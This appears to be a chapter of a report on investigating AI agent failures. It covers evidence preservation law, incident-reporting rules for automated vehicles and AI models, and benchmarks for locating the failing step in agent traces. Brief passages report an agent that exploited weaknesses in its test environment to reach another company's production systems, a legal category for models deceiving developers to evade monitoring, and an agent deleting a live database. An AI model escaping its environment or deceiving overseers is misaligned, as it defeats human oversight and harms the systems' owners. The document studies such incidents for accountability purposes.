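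The presumption for non-disclosure probably would not apply in that case, because a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence at its disposal. The claimant could still argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult, but would also have to show that a defect or causal link was likely. The directive imposes no general duty to preserve evidence before a lawsuit, so the consequences of deliberate deletion depend largely on national law.

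US law deals with deletion more directly, through Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavorable, or decide the whole case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, and even gross negligence does not meet that standard.

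If the retailer's agent had deleted the database in the United States, the outcome would depend on when and why the vendor lost the trace:

- If the vendor's software deleted it after 30 days under an ordinary policy, and nobody had yet complained or had reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule would not apply.
- If the retailer's lawyers wrote on the fifth day and the vendor forgot to switch off automatic deletion, the judge could order measures to repair the harm.
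- If an employee read the letter and then deleted the trace to keep it out of court, the judge could tell the jury to presume the worst.

A claimant often has to prove intent using records held by the same company whose record is missing. The *Benavides* claimants could not prove intent in the case of Tesla's missing crash file. They had also recovered the data by then, and Rule 37(e) covers only information that cannot be replaced.

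A US court can also order a company to keep records. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came only after the lawsuits had begun.

Some state courts have been willing to shift the burden of proof without finding intent. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a hospital could not produce the record of a patient's surgery. The Florida Supreme Court held that if the record was missing because of the hospital's negligence, and its absence hindered the patient in proving her case, the hospital would have to prove that it had not performed the surgery negligently. The reasoning fits an agent's missing trace well, because the vendor, like the hospital, controls whether the record exists.

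### Should the burden of proof shift?

The main argument for shifting the burden of proof is that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people those products injure, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes. The law firm CMS reports that many respondents to the public consultation before the directive considered the burden of proof an obstacle. The imbalance is especially large for AI agents, because the vendor decides what the scaffolding logs and an outsider cannot recreate the log later.

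The threat of a presumption also gives companies a reason to disclose. Suppose a vendor faces 100 similar claims, and its logs would show a defect in 40 of them. Without the logs, each claimant has a 40% chance of being right, so all of them lose if they have to show that a defect is more likely than not. If the vendor can withhold the logs without penalty, it will. But if withholding them leads courts to presume a defect in all 100 cases, the vendor does better to disclose the logs, win 60 cases and pay damages in the other 40.

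The main drawback of presuming a defect when the logs are gone is that, with the same numbers, the vendor pays 60 claimants whose losses it did not cause. Leaving the burden of proof on the claimants would produce fewer errors, since only 40 deserving people would get nothing. A presumption is therefore easiest to defend when the company still has the record or should have kept it, and harder to defend when the company deleted the record on schedule to protect its users' privacy.

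Manufacturers also have reason to worry about the presumption for excessive difficulty. Nearly any claim about a language model involves technical complexity, and proving that an agent was not defective can be as hard as proving that it was. Claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which limits this risk, but how much depends on the country's usual standard of proof. In Germany, where a claimant normally has to convince the judge almost fully, accepting "likely" makes a claim considerably easier to prove. In Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already enough, it may help claimants very little.

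The case for a rebuttable presumption seems strong where the company controls the evidence, because the company can protect itself by keeping good records. But the directive gives a company little reason to keep a log beyond the legal minimum if it expects the log to be unfavorable, because deleting it on schedule may be safer than disclosing it. Requiring the company to preserve the log as soon as it learns of a serious incident would largely remove that advantage, without making it keep every user's data for ten years.

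## Who is told of an incident, and what do the reports contain?

A court can order a company to disclose a log only if someone has discovered the harm and sued, and a safety board can investigate only incidents it hears about. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report, but neither necessarily shows that automation was on. An agent that leaks data may leave no visible sign. Governments therefore require some companies to report incidents themselves.

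### Crashes involving automation

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers, equipment makers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes. NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and applies only to the companies it names. A crash can be reportable if partial automation or an automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a driver taking over at the last moment does not exempt the company from reporting.

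The 2025 amendment loosened several requirements, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain.

| Result of the crash | Deadline before the change | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to the hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving system | 5 days | 5 days |
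| Vehicle towed away, partial automation | 5 days | No report, unless another row applies |
| Lesser damage, automated driving system | Monthly, for every crash | Monthly, with exceptions for minor damage |

The exceptions in the last row mostly cover robotaxis that another vehicle hit, causing no more than $1,000 of damage.

NHTSA lost little by dropping the one-day deadline. It said its own follow-up often began several days after a report, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes. The change for towed vehicles matters more. If a car using partial automation drives into a ditch and needs a tow truck, but its airbags don't deploy and nobody goes to the hospital, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash, even though the cause could be the same as in a fatal one.

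An incident must also involve a physical impact to be reportable under the order. The Waymo robotaxi that passed a stopped school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the order did not require a report. Several commenters asked NHTSA to widen the order, but the agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It said that reporting near misses would add to companies' workload, and that it also learns of problems from consumer complaints and the press. Those other sources worked in Austin partly because the school buses had cameras.

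### How a manufacturer finds out

The deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of a crash, not from the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. But the order does not require a company to search for crashes.

Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911 and sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Separate Ford programs collected BlueCruise data wirelessly, but that data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. Ford therefore had no automatic way to identify the crashes it had to report, so a four-day difference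 in the deadline would have mattered very little.

The NTSB found that manufacturers differed widely in how many incidents involving partial automation they reported from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker reported more than 99. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than 10. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine major carmakers other than Tesla had the equipment for partial automation.

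The Board concluded that crashes are probably underreported, mainly because manufacturers other than Tesla receive less data from their cars. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents through wireless vehicle data. The Board's explanation is convincing, but it does not account for the whole gap between Tesla's report count and those of other carmakers. The remaining 17% of Tesla's reports, about 415, roughly match the 430 or so that all other carmakers submitted from every source. Tesla drivers may also use partial automation more, Tesla's system may crash more often, or its crashes may attract more attention. The figures are good evidence that reports are missing, but they are not enough to determine how many are missing or whose system is safest.

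A manufacturer that collects less data has fewer crashes to report. Consumer Reports (2026) proposed that any company technically able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to identify and report crashes. The NTSB went further and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. Even a definition that broad leaves out crashes that the company receives no information about.

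### What a crash report contains

A report lists the company, vehicle, month of the crash, road conditions and what the vehicle hit, and includes a written account of the crash. The form is meant to help NHTSA choose which crashes to investigate, so it collects basic facts but not the vehicle's logs. Companies must update certain fields when they learn something new, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says they need not look for more information.

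The public sees less of a report than NHTSA does, because a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the written account. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This objection is strongest for the written account, the only field that can describe a sequence of events. Without it, a researcher may know that a robotaxi hit a cyclist, but not whether the car turned into the cyclist's path.

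Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Suppose one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles, and another has 20 in 2 million. The second company's crash rate is five times as high, but the public file shows only that the first had more crashes. NHTSA says the program is an early warning system and was not designed for such comparisons.

NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of the reports, because verification would delay them and the agency can investigate important cases itself. That is reasonable for a first notification, as long as nobody treats the report as a finding. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

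### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises such products where the incident occurred. The definition, which appears in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
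- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. According to SpringLex, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists shorter limits of 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several EU countries.

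The provider therefore makes the first judgment about causation, usually before any outsider has seen the evidence, and it may prefer to find no link. The "reasonable likelihood" standard limits this problem because the provider cannot wait for proof before reporting. NHTSA's order largely avoids the problem, since a carmaker must report a qualifying crash even if it is sure the automation played no part.

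These incidents can also be hard to discover. If the hospital's hiring agent penalized applicants for time spent raising children, that could breach discrimination law and count as a serious incident. But a vendor that never compares the scores of applicants with and without career gaps may not find out. Even a vendor that notices a difference has to decide whether it amounts to a breach. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says that one of the main problems with the rules is the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly.

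The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If a faulty agent is still causing harm, the provider can therefore send a brief report that describes the planned fix, and then install it.

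This gives the evidence only limited protection. It restricts investigations that alter the system, so it is unclear whether it would stop a routine software update. It also does not expressly require the provider to keep a copy of the old version, which an investigator would need to rerun the incident.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus partly fills that gap. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The AI Office can order the company to retain data and documents, give access to the system and explain how it works. An order could preserve a trace that the vendor would otherwise delete after 30 days, but only if the AI Office learns of the incident before then.

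The postponement of the logging duties applies to obligations for high-risk systems in general, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so companies have until at least December 2027 to prepare. The draft guidance and reporting template that accompanied the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement assumed a start in August 2026 because they predate the postponement.

### Rules for the most capable models

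The European Commission (2025) notes that its draft guidance does not cover the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents separately, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds these providers either way. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template based on the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

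California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law and set a start date of January 1, 2027. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework, a voluntary template of 29 items meant to make reports from different countries comparable.

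| Framework | Who reports | What triggers a report | How soon | Causal analysis or logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | Serious harm or a serious security breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Root cause analysis, covering relevant inputs and outputs; no complete logs |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Neither; a short description |
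| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | Neither; a short description |
| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts it | An AI incident | No deadline | Neither |

The EU code is the only one of these that requires an explanation of the cause. A signatory has to describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The first report doesn't need to include all of this, but the signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the relevant records for at least five years. This is a much better basis for an investigation than California's short description, although the company still writes the analysis.

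California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This last category doesn't require harm, so California collects reports of one kind of near miss, while NHTSA collects none.

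The loss of the retailer's database would not be a reportable incident in California, because nobody died or was injured and the agent did not deceive its developer. Under the EU code, the company that made the underlying model might have to report the loss as serious harm to property, if business data counts as property. That company would first have to learn of the loss, most likely from the vendor or the retailer, and they may have little reason to mention it.

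### What public databases hold

California keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that rely on the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, groups news stories and public submissions about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events by automatically scanning news coverage.

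A typical entry in an incident database describes the event, the harm and the companies involved, and links to news stories. It rarely includes the model version, the prompt, the tool calls or the permissions, because journalists seldom have them. A claim about the cause may come from the company, an angry customer or a reporter's guess. Readers also cannot calculate how often a product fails, because the databases do not record how much people use it. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the reason may be that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that the press covers it more.

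The entries can still be useful in court. If the retailer's lawyers found several earlier cases of coding agents deleting live databases, they could argue that the vendor should have foreseen the risk. Those cases would help to show that the vendor was careless, but not what caused this deletion.

### Should AI have its own investigation board?

NHTSA and the AI Office can demand records, but their main job is to enforce rules. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to oversee important systems and investigate their failures. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate self-driving car incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame or liability.

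One argument for such a board is that, with the NTSB's powers, it could demand both the vendor's scaffolding and the model provider's records and compare them, while the retailer would have to sue to inspect either. It could also develop expertise that few courts or customers have, and engineers may speak more openly to investigators who are not trying to establish liability.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows that an outside inquiry can be useful even without the power to compel evidence. The government set it up in 2022 to review major cybersecurity incidents. One review covered a 2023 incident in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had publicly suggested that the key leaked through a file saved after a software crash. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence of such a file containing the key, and the company corrected its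 account in March 2024 after repeated questions from the board.

In the same case, the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, partly because Microsoft no longer had the relevant logs. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major intrusion. An AI board would need its own legal basis to make it harder to shut down, and it would still depend on companies having kept their records.

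Secrecy is a harder problem because AI companies would object to sharing model weights, safety filters and customers' conversations, and publishing exactly how an attack worked could help others repeat it. Investigators could examine this material on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions, but then outsiders could not check the reasoning. The law might also keep the board's conclusions out of lawsuits, as it does with the NTSB's.

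A board would also be expensive and slow. The NTSB took about two years to report on the BlueCruise crashes, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period. The board could investigate only a small share of incidents, so it would need a way to choose them. It would often learn more from near misses and cases that reveal a new kind of failure than from the most damaging accidents, but those are the incidents it is least likely to hear about under current rules.

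The most basic objection is that investigators lack agreed methods for explaining an agent's failures. After a car crash, they can calculate speeds from tire marks and test the brakes. For an agent, they have no comparable standard procedure for identifying the step that caused a failure or for testing whether a different input would have prevented it. This justifies starting with a small board and a few well-documented cases, but it is a weak reason to wait, because accident investigators developed many of their methods by investigating accidents.

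## How well can software find the step at which an agent failed?

Researchers are trying to automate failure attribution by having a program, usually a language model, read the trace of a failed run and identify the responsible agent and step.

Automation is attractive because traces can be very long. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in the company's test environment and then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, and that on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

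### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on the problem uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents worked on research and web-browsing tasks. Software assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and developers designed it by hand in the other 58. Traces from the hand-designed teams averaged 29 steps, compared with 9 for the others. Experts labeled one agent and one step in each trace as responsible for the failure.

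The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a model to find that step:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops when it decides that it has reached the error.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

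*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that read the whole trace at once named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases, but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Models were best at finding the step when they went through the trace step by step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act a dozen times in one run, and a model can pick the wrong one of those steps and still name the right agent. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that step accuracy on Who&When also fell with trace length, from about 15% for traces of ten steps to nearly zero for those approaching 100.

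Some of these failures were probably impossible to diagnose. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the prompts and other inputs it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the runs, nobody could reliably find the error from the outputs alone.

### Results in 2026

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on 63 of the shorter traces and 28 of the longer ones. The table gives the percentage of traces each model got right.

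| Model | Agent, shorter traces | Step, shorter traces | Agent, longer traces | Step, longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, a small open model | 30 | 13 | 46 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. Each longer trace counts for 3.6 percentage points, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at finding the step is a single trace. When Raj and colleagues tested the models on all 126 shorter traces, Opus 4.8 was right on 37% rather than 46%, while GPT-5.5 was right on 52%. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

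Even the longer of these traces are short compared with the records of a modern coding agent. Raj and colleagues therefore built a test from 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. People had labeled each run with the type of its first consequential error, so the test scores whether software identifies that type, not the exact step.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 when it answered once. Its score rose to 0.608 when the researchers prompted it three more times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. Prompting it only to reconsider had almost no effect (0.479). GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either kind of prompt.

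On the short Who&When traces, the same method lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 52% to 44%. The model had already read nearly everything in them, and Raj and colleagues think the extra prompts mainly pressured it into changing its answer. An investigator who keeps asking a model to think again may lead it to abandon a correct diagnosis.

### What full records add

Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing inputs matter. For 220 failures from three agent systems, they recorded each agent's inputs and outputs, along with what they call metadata, which includes the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design and code. They then hid parts of this record from the diagnosing model.

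| What the model could use | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| Outputs and metadata | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| The full record | 66 | 30 |
| The full record, plus reruns from suspect steps | 67 | 33 |

Inputs and metadata help more together than separately, perhaps because a model needs an agent's instructions to evaluate what the agent did with its inputs. This supports Ezell and colleagues' advice to keep prompts and outside information as well as actions.

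The model still picked the wrong step in about two-thirds of cases, even though it had the correct answer to each task. Without the answer, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26%. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

The timing of the error also made a big difference in one of the three systems, in which an "orchestrator" agent plans the work and assigns it to the others. The model found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may do no visible harm until another agent fails to carry it out much later, and a model that relies on visible signs of trouble will then tend to attribute the failure to that agent.

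### Planted errors and natural ones

Labeling traces by hand is slow, so some researchers generate the labels automatically. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to label more than 2,000 failures from six agent systems.

For each failed run, a language model given the correct answer went through the trace from the beginning. At each step it proposed a small correction, without giving away the whole solution, and the system reran the rest of the task. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled as the failure step. For each successful run, the researchers corrupted one step and continued the run from there. If the run then failed, the corrupted step was labeled as the failure step.

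A small model trained on these labels beat much larger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Because the labels come from actual reruns, they are better evidence of causation than an expert's reading. But an agent may act differently each time, so a single successful rerun could be luck. The correcting model could also give a helpful hint at a step where nothing had gone wrong, and that step would then be labeled as the error.

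Another drawback of planted errors is that they may be unusually easy to find. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the successful beginning of a run and then inserting one error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and character sequences in each step. It found the step with the planted error in 91% of the 6,257 failures with text traces. On 218 of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same method found the right step in only 27%.

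The comparison is not entirely fair, because the natural traces were about four times as long and there were far fewer to train on. But the classifier found 87% of the planted errors even after the researchers removed the task description and hid the words that carried the content, which suggests that it partly learned to recognize what a planted error looks like. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems left out of its training, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always choosing the last step.

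A vendor may advertise an attribution tool as 90% accurate. Before relying on it, an investigator should find out whether that figure comes from a test on natural failures, and whether the tool was trained on the same kind of agent.

### Do models contain an answer they fail to give?

A model might process a trace well enough to locate the error but then name the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues looked for this in seven small open models, whose activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) can be inspected. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations at the end of each step whether that step is the labeled error.

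They also tried to correct the models' answers directly, with a method called grafting. It uses two groups of attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of a text. Heads in the first group tended to focus on the labeled error, and heads in the second strongly influenced the stated answer. Grafting takes the step that most heads in the first group focus on and pushes the second group toward naming it.

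The table shows the range of step accuracy across the seven models. The range for prompting is based on each model's best result from three ways of asking.

| Method | Shorter traces (%) | Longer traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11 to 24 | 4 to 18 |
| Grafting | 22 to 38 | 11 to 29 |
| Probe | 37 to 48 | 18 to 29 |

Both methods beat prompting for every model on both sets of traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know more than they say.

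The grafting result gives this some support, because grafting changed the models' own answers. The probe is weaker evidence because it was trained on labeled failures from the same benchmark, while the prompted models were not. It may have learned what labeled errors usually look like instead of detecting a conclusion the model had already reached. Duan and colleagues' classifier, which uses no language model, found the right step in 37% of the shorter Who&When traces, about as often as the weakest probes. The larger commercial models were right on 43% to 52% of the shorter traces when simply asked, and nobody has shown that they have a similar gap.

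### Which step counts as the decisive one?

All these scores depend on how each study defines the step at which the agent failed. Who&When labels the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, as do Zhang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch mistakes.

Suppose the retailer had used a team of agents to free up storage.

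| Step | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Requested a list of unused databases, and a check before any deletion |
| 2 | Researcher | Read the old note and listed the customer database as unused |
| 3 | Analyst | Correctly calculated how much space deleting it would free |
| 4 | Checker | Approved the deletion without opening the connection log, which showed that the database was in use |
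| 5 | Deletion script | Deleted the database, as it always does after an approval |
| 6 | Reporter | Told the retailer that the job was done |

Step 2 is the earliest step at which a correction would have saved the database. If the researcher had found out that the database was in use, nobody would have proposed deleting it. But the loss became inevitable only at step 4, because the checker could still have stopped it until then.

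Under the but-for test, both mistakes are causes, since the database would have survived if either one had been avoided. By convention, benchmarks name only one, to make scoring easier. If one company supplied the researcher and another supplied the checker, that convention would determine which company's product the software identified as the cause.

Analysts can also disagree about how to apply each definition. The earliest correction depends on how much an analyst may change. An ideal planner could have told the team at step 1 to ignore any note more than a month old, which would also have saved the database. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by allowing only small corrections to a local error. Inevitability depends on which futures count as possible. If an AI agent that refused one approved deletion in a hundred had carried out step 5, failure would have become inevitable only when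 that agent issued the command.

When no single correction would prevent the failure, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would reduce it the most. This works if the failure can be partial, as when correcting one step leaves a report with three wrong figures instead of five. It would not help with overdetermined failures, such as the crash of the car with the failed sensor and disabled brakes. Those failures call for something like the Halpern–Pearl definition.

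Wang and colleagues' method uses a model to map how the steps depend on one another, then to simulate correcting each candidate step. It improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

### How far do experts agree?

If several steps can reasonably count as the cause, a benchmark with one correct answer will mark some good diagnoses as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that accepts several answers. Three experts independently read 289 traces and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. For each one, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

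All three experts marked only 16% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. Some disagreements were about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

The benchmark ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a model from 0 to 1 on how closely its ranking matches. Each model diagnosed every trace three times, and its ranking put the steps it named most often first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on traces from automatically assembled teams, where random guessing scored 0.31. On the longer traces from hand-designed teams, it scored 0.44 and guessing scored 0.13.

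In and colleagues are only partly right that models had seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks were flawed, rather than because the models lacked the ability. Their ranking score gives partial credit, so it can't be compared with the share of steps a model gets exactly right. Their experts also had no shared rule for choosing steps and could mark as many as they liked, which made disagreement more likely.

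Chen and colleagues' experts, who each had to choose one agent and one step, agreed more. Before discussing their answers, they scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They seem to have agreed with one another much more often than the software agreed with them, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the software's errors.

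People agree most on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures on a software engineering benchmark. Their agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale, and the best automated system reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and gave plausible excuses for the agent. A vendor that used such a model to investigate its own product could unintentionally get an answer that favors the product.

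Using several models has had mixed results. Combining models from different companies raised In and colleagues' score on the longer traces from 0.44 to 0.50. But on a different benchmark, Raj and colleagues had four models vote, and the panel scored 0.43, below the 0.48 that Opus 4.8 scored alone. A panel may be better at collecting plausible candidate steps than at choosing among them.

### What an investigator can do with the answer

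A forensic explanation needs an accurate sequence of events, and attribution software takes that sequence from the trace. If the scaffolding failed to save some of the model's tool calls, as Dai and colleagues found with SWE-agent, the software will work from an incomplete record. Raj and colleagues also warn that the reasoning of many commercial models is hidden, so the real error may be in text that nobody outside the company can see.

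Most of the software does not test its counterfactual either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers define the decisive step by what would happen if it were changed, but often have a model guess this from the transcript instead of running the agent with that step changed.

Naming a step also does not identify the duty or design choice behind the failure. The answer "the checker, at step 4" may be correct, but the checker may have skipped the connection log because the vendor never gave it access or never told it to look there.

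Some causes leave little or no sign in the trace. The retailer had moved its live records into the old database long before the run began, and no step records that decision. Technical faults can also be hard to recognize. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes 275 test runs, most with a deliberately introduced fault such as a failed tool, a long delay or a message sent to the wrong agent. Models had to choose among ten types of fault using telemetry, the measurements a system collects while it runs. The best reported model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right 24.8% of the time.

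Raj and colleagues' categories include faults outside the model, such as those in the scaffolding, the environment or the program that grades the result. On its first attempt, Opus 4.8 found only 5% of the runs in which the benchmark was defective. After one prompt to keep searching, it found 50%, with no false alarms. A model that attributes a failure to the agent may therefore not have checked for other causes yet.

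Anyone who has the trace can easily check the evidence for a diagnosis by reading the step the software named, so the software is most useful for deciding what to read first. On the shorter Who&When traces, Duan and colleagues' classifier included the labeled step among its top three candidates 78% of the time. These traces average only nine steps, though, and ranking the steps by how many words they shared with the task achieved 66%. Even a rough ranking could still save weeks in a case with 70,000 messages, because In and colleagues' experts needed about half an hour to annotate each of the longer traces, which averaged 33 steps. The investigator should still read the early planning steps, even if they aren't on the list, because the software may be most likely to miss errors there.

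## Can a counterfactual be tested by running the incident again?

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Within days, Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. No human was driving, so the 14 mph figure is a counterfactual and had to come from a simulation.

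The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The empty robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street, where it was heading north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, on the side away from the robotaxi, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The robotaxi hit her with the area around its right headlight. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended 40 feet earlier, a distance the robotaxi would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

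Police said the student had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

### How Waymo built the comparison

Waymo has used "what if" simulations for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 29 happened only in simulations of what the company's cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over.

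The post about Santa Monica calls the model "peer-reviewed" but doesn't name it. It appears to be NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo uses it:

1. **Reconstruct the scene.** For their study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, an outside engineering firm worked from police reports, photographs and crash recorders. In Santa Monica, the robotaxi's own sensors could supply much of this.
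2. **Estimate when the driver responds.** The model driver expects the road to stay clear and abandons that expectation as evidence against it builds up. Analysts mark by hand when the surprising evidence starts and ends. A statistical model, fitted to real crashes and near-crashes, converts this into a single response time.
3. **Simulate the response.** Braking builds up over 0.28 seconds to 8.3 m/s², about 0.85 g. The simulation tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result.
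4. **Compare the outcomes**, such as the speed at impact or the risk of serious injury.

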